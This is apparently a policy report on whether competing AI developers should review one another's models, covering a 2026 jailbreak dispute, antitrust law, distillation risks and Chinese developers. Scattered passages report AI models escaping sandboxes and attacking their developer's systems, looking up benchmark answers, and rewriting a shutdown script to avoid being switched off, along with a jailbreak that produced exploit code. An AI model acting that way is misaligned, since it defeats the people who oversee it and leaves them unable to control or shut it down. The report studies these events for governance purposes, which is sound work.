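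On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Nolan reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

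Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company ignored a warning. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science advisory council, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence. A company that considers a flaw trivial may well look uncooperative to an official who considers it dangerous. Musk's plan would face the same dispute, because it brings in governments only when a developer ignores a serious warning.

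The jailbreak was a simple request for Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

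Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it by giving the same task to public models. Dozens of security experts were also already asking the government to lift the order. In a letter described in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026), they argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people who use them to find and fix weaknesses.

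The South China Morning Post (2026) reports in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* that the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, about a fortnight after the ban. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

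By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published its own assessment. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

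### Was it an honest alarm?

Amazon was probably sincere. As an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, it stood to lose money from a shutdown, although it also trains competing models. In the notation above, its b was small and may have been negative. Most of the companies Musk wants as reviewers have no such stake in one another's success. The case shows that a competitor's warning can prompt a government to act within a day, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary rival would be honest.

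The warning was also accurate, since Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. The dispute was over how much it mattered. The simple model leaves out this kind of case because it assumes that an alarm is either true or false. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would always get through. A rival that wants to delay a launch can therefore look for a real but minor jailbreak and describe it as a disaster. Other companies could repeat the test and confirm the finding, so the rival would run little risk of exposure.

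Reviewers need a way to measure how serious a fault is as well as whether it exists. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can already do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
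- How easily could someone else find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the others, because asking a model to fix some code requires no special skill. Anthropic's outline did not explain how to combine the scores, so two companies could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to stop a launch. The companies writing the scale would also have to follow it, so they share an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

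Before raising an alarm, a reviewer should have to try the same task on several public models and report those results alongside its finding. This check would have been quick in June, and officials would then have known on the Thursday whether Fable 5 was giving attackers anything new.

The aftermath may also discourage future warnings. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A company that reports a rival to the government now has to consider that its own next model may be restricted too. This makes false alarms less attractive, but it also gives competitors another reason to keep quiet about real faults.

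### Film ratings

According to 李's transcript, Musk told the All-In Summit that having competitors grade one another's work had gone rather well in film and video games. But competitors don't grade one another's work in either industry. A board of parents who work for the ratings organisation rates American films, and a body separate from the publishers issues the main American video game ratings.

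The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, introduced its ratings in November 1968. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that governments could keep some material from children, and the studios preferred their own system to a patchwork of local censors. Musk has the same motive in mind for AI companies, which may avoid stricter government control by policing themselves.

The parents on the board watch a film and vote on its rating. A studio that dislikes the result can cut scenes and resubmit the film, or appeal. People from other studios and from cinemas sit on the appeals board, but they hear a case only after the parents have voted, and overturning a rating takes a two-thirds vote. If studios rated one another's films, one could give a competitor's big Christmas release an adults-only rating and take much of its audience.

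Submitting a film for a rating is voluntary, but the major studios have agreed to, and most cinemas enforce the ratings. Many cinemas refuse to show films with the adults-only rating, so studios usually re-edit to avoid it. In AI, the cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models are roughly equivalent to cinemas. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to offer a model that had not been reviewed. But all three also develop models, so they would sometimes be enforcing a verdict against a competitor.

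Film ratings are a poor guide to testing AI models. A parent can judge whether a scene would upset a ten-year-old, and a wrong rating does little damage. Judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes specialists, and the people best qualified often work for the developer or its rivals. A neutral body would have to hire some of them away, as several proposals for an industry standards body assume.

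### How nuclear operators review one another

Nuclear power comes closer to what Musk describes. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own permanent staff and experienced people from other operators. The team typically spends about two weeks watching the plant's employees work. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

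INPO does not publish the scores, but chief executives learn one another's results, and none of them wants to run the worst-rated plant. A bad score also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the scores when setting premiums. The insurer requires INPO membership, and federal rules require operators to carry property insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to order a reactor to shut down.

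Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, showed why INPO needs the regulator. INPO had rightly criticised the plant's management for years, but it hadn't improved enough. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It also sends teams from other operators to review plants, and it keeps the results confidential. WANO has no power to close a reactor, so it depends on its members' cooperation and on each country's regulator.

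The table compares these arrangements with the September version of Musk's plan.

| | Film ratings | INPO | Rival review of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Parents who work for the ratings body | INPO staff with people from other operators | Competing developers |
| Do the reviewers gain from a bad verdict? | No | Very little | Yes, if it delays a launch |
| What does the public see? | The rating and a short reason | No scores | A declaration that a release is unsafe, if the developer leaves a fault unfixed |
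| What gives the verdict force? | Studios' agreement and cinemas' policies | Insurers, other chief executives and a regulator | Legal liability and appeals to government, according to Musk |

An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public and regulators against all nuclear operators, so each operator has a selfish reason to care about the others' safety. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June suggest that AI developers are starting to depend on one another in the same way.

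Nuclear operators and AI developers differ most in how directly they compete. When INPO began, most American operators were utilities with regional monopolies. If a plant in Pennsylvania closed, a utility in California could not take its customers, so an engineer who found a fault in another company's plant had no sales target in mind. AI developers compete for the same customers, and OpenAI's can switch to Claude or Grok in an afternoon.

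AI developers would also lack INPO's permanent staff, agreed standards, insurance requirements and strong regulator. They could hire the staff and agree on standards themselves, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped reviews. But no American regulator has standing power over AI models comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's over reactors. Export controls worked against Anthropic in June, but Congress did not design them for deciding whether a model is safe.

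INPO's mixed teams would be fairly easy to copy. A permanent leader with no ties to any developer could direct a team of testers from several companies, instead of each competitor running its own review. The team would write one report, attach its evidence and include the reply of the developer whose model was tested. A tester who wanted to exaggerate a fault would then have to convince colleagues from other companies, who might also notice a fault that the tester wanted to bury.

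## Is it lawful, and can trade secrets be protected?

Competing developers can almost certainly warn one another about security flaws without breaking American competition law. They could probably also test one another's unreleased models if they didn't discuss prices or product plans. Agreeing to delay a release is legally far riskier. As for trade secrets, server logs would expose a large attempt to copy a model, but they could easily miss a small one and can't record what a tester notices.

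### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company acting alone can't break it, because it covers only agreements. OpenAI, for example, could read a rival's warning and decide by itself to hold back a model without violating Section 1.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. These are illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

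Exchanging commercial information can expose competitors to antitrust liability even if they never agree on how to use it. A developer that knows its rival won't launch until March can take its time, and one that knows the rival's next price has less reason to undercut it. Using a go-between does not remove the legal risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department recently filed statements in two cases about a third-party benchmarking service, one of them involving turkey producers.

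The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce these rules, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. A customer can therefore sue over a safety arrangement even if federal officials approve of it.

### From a bug report to a joint delay

| Case | What passes between the companies | Legal risk | Main precaution |
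|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a vulnerability | A technical flaw and perhaps its fix | Very low | Leave out customers and product plans |
| Sharing test results | How often a model failed, and at what | Low for a public model, higher for an unreleased one | Keep the results away from sales and product staff |
| Reviewing an unreleased model | Access to the model, and so clues to its abilities and launch date | Moderate; a court would probably apply the rule of reason | Use separate testers and let the developer decide when to launch |
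| Jointly agreeing to delay a release | A promise not to sell something yet | High; a court might condemn it outright | Let each company decide alone, or get a legal mandate |

Musk's plan could create a joint delay by accident. If eight companies promise to wait two weeks for reviews before every launch, they have made an agreement about when they will sell their products. They could reduce the risk by holding the review during the developer's own tests, so that no model comes out later than it otherwise would.

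The final step in his plan, an appeal to government, is legally safer. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who lobby together for government action, even if they hope to hurt a rival, unless the lobbying is a sham. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would run a much greater legal risk if they jointly decided not to sell an unreviewed model through their cloud services, since a court could treat that as a boycott.

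Felstead thinks testing one another's models and sharing incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge. He sees the obstacle as uncertainty, because a company may give up a lawful project to avoid years of litigation. He also notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer sensitive commercial information, which is the main legal difference between the 2025 exercise and what Musk wants.

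For joint delays, he examined four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk remains, because one company's failed test still stops another's work. But independent, objective tests would give the companies a reasonable argument for the rule of reason.
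- If a law requires the pause, the companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

In the July version of Musk's plan, rivals warn the developer, which then decides what to do. This is close to the voluntary pause. A neutral judge with binding powers would help to deter false alarms and would make the plan more like the auditor version. But the judge's ruling would hold back only the model under review, so it would restrict much less output than a scheme that stopped every developer.

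Companies might still lose under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a Supreme Court case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers could answer that review by rivals improves the product itself, a benefit courts recognise. This argument is weaker for a joint delay meant to protect people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

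Commitments, notices and compliance checks make a joint delay effective, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they are evidence that the competitors had an agreement.

### Which legal routes already exist?

The simplest route is to ask the Justice Department first, through its business review procedure. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intention. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking because the third answer would leave them worse off. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and private plaintiffs could still sue. The procedure would still be valuable for rival review, because the companies could describe their exact rules on access, staff and launch dates and learn which ones worried the department.

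Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research and testing by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover jointly designed safety tests and shared benchmarks. But it applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding on a call might not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so a clause forbidding launch during a review might not be covered.

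Standards bodies get similar protection when they write technical standards, but the companies that take part do not. Moving the safety call into a standards body would therefore not by itself protect OpenAI or SpaceXAI.

Felstead suggests several changes:

- Congress could amend the research law to allow short, reviewable pauses after a specific danger appears.
- It could exempt companies that share information about frontier risks, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
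- The two federal agencies could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety work.

The old guidelines would have fit poorly anyway. They offered a safety zone to companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, or to research ventures with at least three independent rivals. If all the leading developers joined a safety call, they might have no comparable rivals outside it.

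The 2015 cybersecurity law is a good model for reporting vulnerabilities, but Congress gave it an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. A permanent safety call would need a more durable legal basis.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about the first three cases in the table. The remaining problem in those cases is the cost of defending a lawful arrangement, which a large developer can afford but a small one may not.

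### What have officials said in 2026?

American officials have encouraged cooperation but have not said which safety arrangements they would accept. In February, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on possible new guidance (*Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). Several groups replied with requests about AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for safety and cybersecurity work, and the Mercatus Center asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint research and testing helps competition.

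In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep taking action against unlawful collaboration. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he declined to comment on the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation, except to say that his staff monitor the field. The three companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. If members of an existing forum hesitate to share information about a common threat, they will hesitate more over one another's unreleased models.

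Members of Congress from both parties have drafted an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks proposed in July, would work like this:

1. Companies could exchange information or help in good faith to deal with listed dangers, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.
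2. They could also agree to delay or limit a model. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the scope of the delay, but they would not need its approval.
3. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have internal controls on any other use.
4. In a lawsuit, the company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.
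5. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

This would cover all four cases in the table, but only for the listed dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested for flattery and factual errors in their 2025 exercise, and companies that compared those results would probably not be protected. The burden of proof also matters, because a customer could still sue and force the company to defend its motives.

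Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered a similar text in June. His version would require notice to the FTC as well, and let either agency seek an injunction if it concluded that the companies were acting in bad faith (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

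The idea became much more contentious in September. In his 12 September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt by large companies to keep smaller ones out.

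*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action that customers filed on 18 September on behalf of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow development, largely through Amodei's essay and the approving public replies that Musk, Altman and Hassabis posted the same day.

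If public statements are all the plaintiffs have, the case looks weak, because companies can take the same position without having agreed to. But the plaintiffs may ask to see what the companies said in private, which is a good reason for a safety call to have a written agenda, a lawyer present and a log showing that nobody discussed prices or launches. Even brief praise can become part of such a case, as Musk's praise for Amodei did.

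The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) polled a politically mixed group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance or business review letters would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

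Companies can share vulnerability reports and review released models without new legislation. Before they start reviewing unreleased models, they should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. A standing promise to delay one another's launches would be legally risky without a new law.

The European Union has similar rules, but there is no sign that the European Commission issued a statement in 2026 on safety cooperation between AI developers. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had used regular technical meetings with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission cleared the carmakers' work at those meetings on a common filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise agree on a format for tests, but not on a limit to how safe their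 models should be.

### Would the logs expose copying?

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. In the textbook version, the student is also trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Training reduces −Σ P(w) log Q(w) at each step, where P(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and Q(w) is the student's. An API usually returns only the chosen words, so the student learns from finished answers alone. This is less efficient, but it works, especially if the answers include the teacher's reasoning.

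Musk told the All-In Summit that the logs would make such copying easy to spot. He is right that a developer can see every request, along with its answer, time and account. During a review, the developer also knows who the tester is, unlike when someone copies a public model through fake accounts. Broad copying would stand out because a model trained on the answers needs varied examples, such as mathematics, programming and writing, most of which are irrelevant to a weapons test.

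Narrow copying needs much less data. The table compares three well-known training sets with the safety tests from earlier sections. The token counts are rough estimates based on 100 tokens for a short answer, 1,000 for a jailbreak answer, 5,000 for an answer with reasoning and 500,000 for a long agent task.

| Purpose | Amount | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test like OpenAI's in 2025 | 60 questions in 20 disguises | 1.2 million |
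| Training s1, a 2025 research model | 1,000 answers with reasoning | 5 million |
| Training Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 | 52,000 short answers | 5 million |
| Looking for a fault that appears in 3.1% of agent tasks | 96 trials | 48 million |
| Training DeepSeek's smaller R1 models in 2025 | 800,000 answers, most with reasoning | About 4 billion |
| Looking for a fault that appears once in 1,000 agent tasks | 3,000 trials | 1.5 billion |

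An honest agent test can therefore produce far more text than a small training set contains. The s1 researchers trained an existing open-weight model on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini, including its reasoning, and the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. It already knew a lot of mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length. A frontier developer's model also knows a lot, so a few thousand good examples could help it with a particular skill. None of the three training sets shows how many examples it would take to improve a frontier model in 2026, and a rival with an equally good model might gain almost nothing.

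The content of a tester's requests is a better clue to distillation than their number. A tester may repeat the same task many times to measure how often a fault appears, which gives a student model little new to learn. But varied, realistic tasks make a safety test more reliable and also make an honest review look more like distillation. The most valuable examples for a rival may also come from difficult programming and hacking tasks, which a safety reviewer has good reason to run.

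Even a perfect log can't show what the tester does with the answers afterwards. A rival could run a legitimate test, keep the transcripts and add them to its training data a month later. The Senate bill treats "systematic querying" designed to distil a model as unauthorised access, but the log doesn't show intent. To prove misuse, the developer would need to inspect the rival's training data, hear from an insider or find a trace in the finished model. It could make a trace more likely by watermarking its answers, which means skewing the model's word choices in a pattern that a later test can look for.

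Musk's claim is therefore roughly true for an attempt to copy a whole model, and much too confident for one skill.

### What a tester learns without copying anything

A competent reviewer will learn how good the model is. If the model solves a hacking task that no earlier model could, the reviewer's company learns that the task is possible and perhaps which line of research to fund. According to 李's transcript, an interviewer at the summit suggested that mutual testing could also show whether companies exaggerate their models' abilities or take different approaches, and Musk agreed. That may make companies more honest, but rivals would get the information before customers did.

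If reviews start two weeks before launch, a competitor invited to test a model can also infer roughly when it will be released. The competitor could then bring forward its own launch, cut prices or delay a customer's contract renewal until it had a response ready. The speed of the model's replies can hint at its size, and the pattern of refusals shows how the developer has arranged its filters. A tester might remember all of this without downloading any transcripts.

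Trade secret law gives only partial protection. A developer can show a secret to a competitor without losing protection if it takes reasonable steps to keep the secret confidential. But American law generally permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. The review contract would have to forbid reverse engineering and any training on the model's answers.

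### What does protection cost?

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Large-scale copying | Reviewers miss rare faults and long agent tasks |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Taking transcripts away | The developer may see private test questions; reviewers lose some of their own tools |
| Separate test teams | Most leaks to product and training staff | Reviewers can't consult colleagues who know the most about training |
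| A neutral host that runs rivals' tests | Direct access by competitors, and sight of the questions by the developer | Reviewers adapt more slowly unless they can work with the host live |
| Contractual penalties | Deliberate misuse that someone can prove | Nervous reviewers may avoid tests that resemble copying |

Rate limits are a poor main protection. A cap of 50 million written tokens would allow the 96 agent trials, but it would also let a reviewer collect ten training sets the size of s1's. The same cap would block a search for a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, which would need 30 times as many tokens. Developers should limit the number of different tasks more tightly than the number of repeats, and let the reviewer explain why it needs more.

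Testing at the developer's offices works well for reasoning traces, which are especially useful for distillation. A reviewer could read them on a screen there and take away only notes. As with an API, though, the developer may learn the reviewer's private questions. Reviewers could bring some questions on their own locked-down computers, but they would still have to submit them to the model.

Companies in merger talks already use separate teams, often called clean teams, to examine a competitor's confidential data. Testers who review a rival's model should likewise have no part in training, pricing or launch decisions, and should stay out of those jobs for perhaps six months afterwards. This separation would help protect trade secrets and also help with competition law. It would strain staffing in a month with four launches, because each company would have to keep skilled people away from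 its own models, where they might otherwise improve the safeguards.

As with false alarms, a financial penalty has to be large to deter misuse that is hard to prove. If the chance of proving it is 10%, the penalty has to exceed ten times what the reviewer gains from copying. American courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks more like a punishment than a fair estimate of the loss, so the contract should also allow an independent auditor to search the reviewer's training data. Few developers would welcome that, because training data is among their most valuable secrets.

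The neutral host offers the best balance for most reviews. Rivals would send it their tests, and it would run them and return the failure rates with a selection of transcripts. If the host kept the developer's staff out of its systems, the developer would see the results but not the full set of questions. The developer would have to either put a copy of the model on the host's computers or serve it from a sealed part of its own. The first option creates another place where someone could steal the weights, and the second requires the reviewers to trust that the developer's system is sealed.

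Reviewers' best skill is changing an attack after it nearly works, and they couldn't use it if the host only ran fixed tests. Rivals' testers should therefore be able to work at the host's terminals but leave the transcripts there. The host would also need its own experts to check the grading, since a summary of scores can hide a grader's mistakes.

None of these measures fully conceals an approaching launch. Developers could make the date harder to guess by sending models to the host at fixed intervals, including some they never intend to release, but reviewers would then spend part of their limited time on those.

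## Could Chinese developers take part?

Chinese developers could start exchanging urgent warnings with American ones fairly soon, and foreign testers can already examine some Chinese models before anyone can download them. Letting Chinese companies test unreleased American models would be much harder. The US government accuses several of them of copying American models, both countries restrict what companies may tell foreigners, and either government might exploit a danger that a company reported to warn others.

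### Why include them?

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a review before release matters more for them than for companies that keep their weights private. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, it could still have changed the model or withdrawn it. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers said in August that K3 had broken out of a cybersecurity test environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that K3 was looking for a benchmark's answers online. By August, people had already downloaded copies of K3 that Moonshot could not change, though it could still improve its next model.

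Chinese open-weight models are also close to the frontier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

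On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks. The Commerce Department had forced Mythos 5 and one other model off the market in June. Less than five months later, anyone with the hardware could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no government could recall it.

American companies also rely on Chinese models. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, according to Hugging Face figures in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). A fault in a Chinese model can therefore be a fault in an American product, so American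 developers' customers have a direct interest in finding it.

A lag of several months reduces the danger because defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before an open model catches up, but it only helps organisations that use the time. Open models also have weaker safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

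### What have they promised and published?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and be more open about how they manage risks. The commitments did not specify a level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model.

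The companies have published few safety test results since. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

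Companies may have tested many of these models without publishing the results. The total also averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions for which few people would expect a safety report. Counting only flagship models would be fairer. Still, nine results published by launch in more than five years give outsiders very little information.

DeepSeek has since gone beyond a general promise. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek places every new model in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tiers.

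| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, extra safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
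| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The same analysis must show a margin of safety, and the committee must approve |

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so it could approve the first and refuse the second. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek wants to publish must go through tests without the filters on its online service. This makes sense because the filters don't come with the download. In a stricter test, testers would also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

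DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases. But it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin, so outsiders would have to trust the company on the most important decision in the policy.

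The tiers also change as other companies release models. Once Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would count as L1 in that area and avoid the committee. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. But it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. 程 reports that DeepSeek also records how much a release adds to the cumulative risk, which might catch a series of small increases. A fixed standard shared by several developers would be more reliable.

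DeepSeek has also paid for an outside test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. But without the outer safeguards, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. The model often recognised this kind of test, so Concordia AI advises caution about the result. The report appeared in late November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name.

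### Holding back weights and hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. It removed security-related material from two stages of training, then measured the effect on a private test of models' ability to write working attacks on real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. It was still far better than K3, which solved 33.3%.

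Moonshot does not want its open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in a cyberattack. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) quotes the company as placing the model behind closed ones that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison because it rests on a private benchmark. The British result in December offers a partial check. It put K3.1 Pro level with a model from June, which is roughly what one would expect from Moonshot's rule.

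MiniMax, another Chinese developer, kept some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model in December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax will offer them to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. M4 had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, and had found many previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It had also escaped from a sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them. Safety calls are meant for events like this, which closely resembles what happened at OpenAI in July.

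Like the White House's system of trusted partners, MiniMax's restriction gives domestic organisations the most capable tools first. But if M4 can find flaws in software used worldwide, foreign users need warnings about those flaws too.

### Distillation and mistrust

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which would be obvious participants in Musk's plan. An American developer that gave one of them access to an unreleased model would be helping a company its own government had just accused of copying American models.

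Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, and no law bans it as such, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

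Keeping Chinese companies out of rival review would not stop distillation, because the agencies' complaint is about copying through existing access to American models. The larger problem is that, if American closed models are several months ahead, Chinese reviewers would learn what is coming next at the frontier, while American reviewers of Chinese models would mostly see abilities they already knew about. But Chinese developers that publish their weights already let American competitors study their finished models in far more detail than an API would allow.

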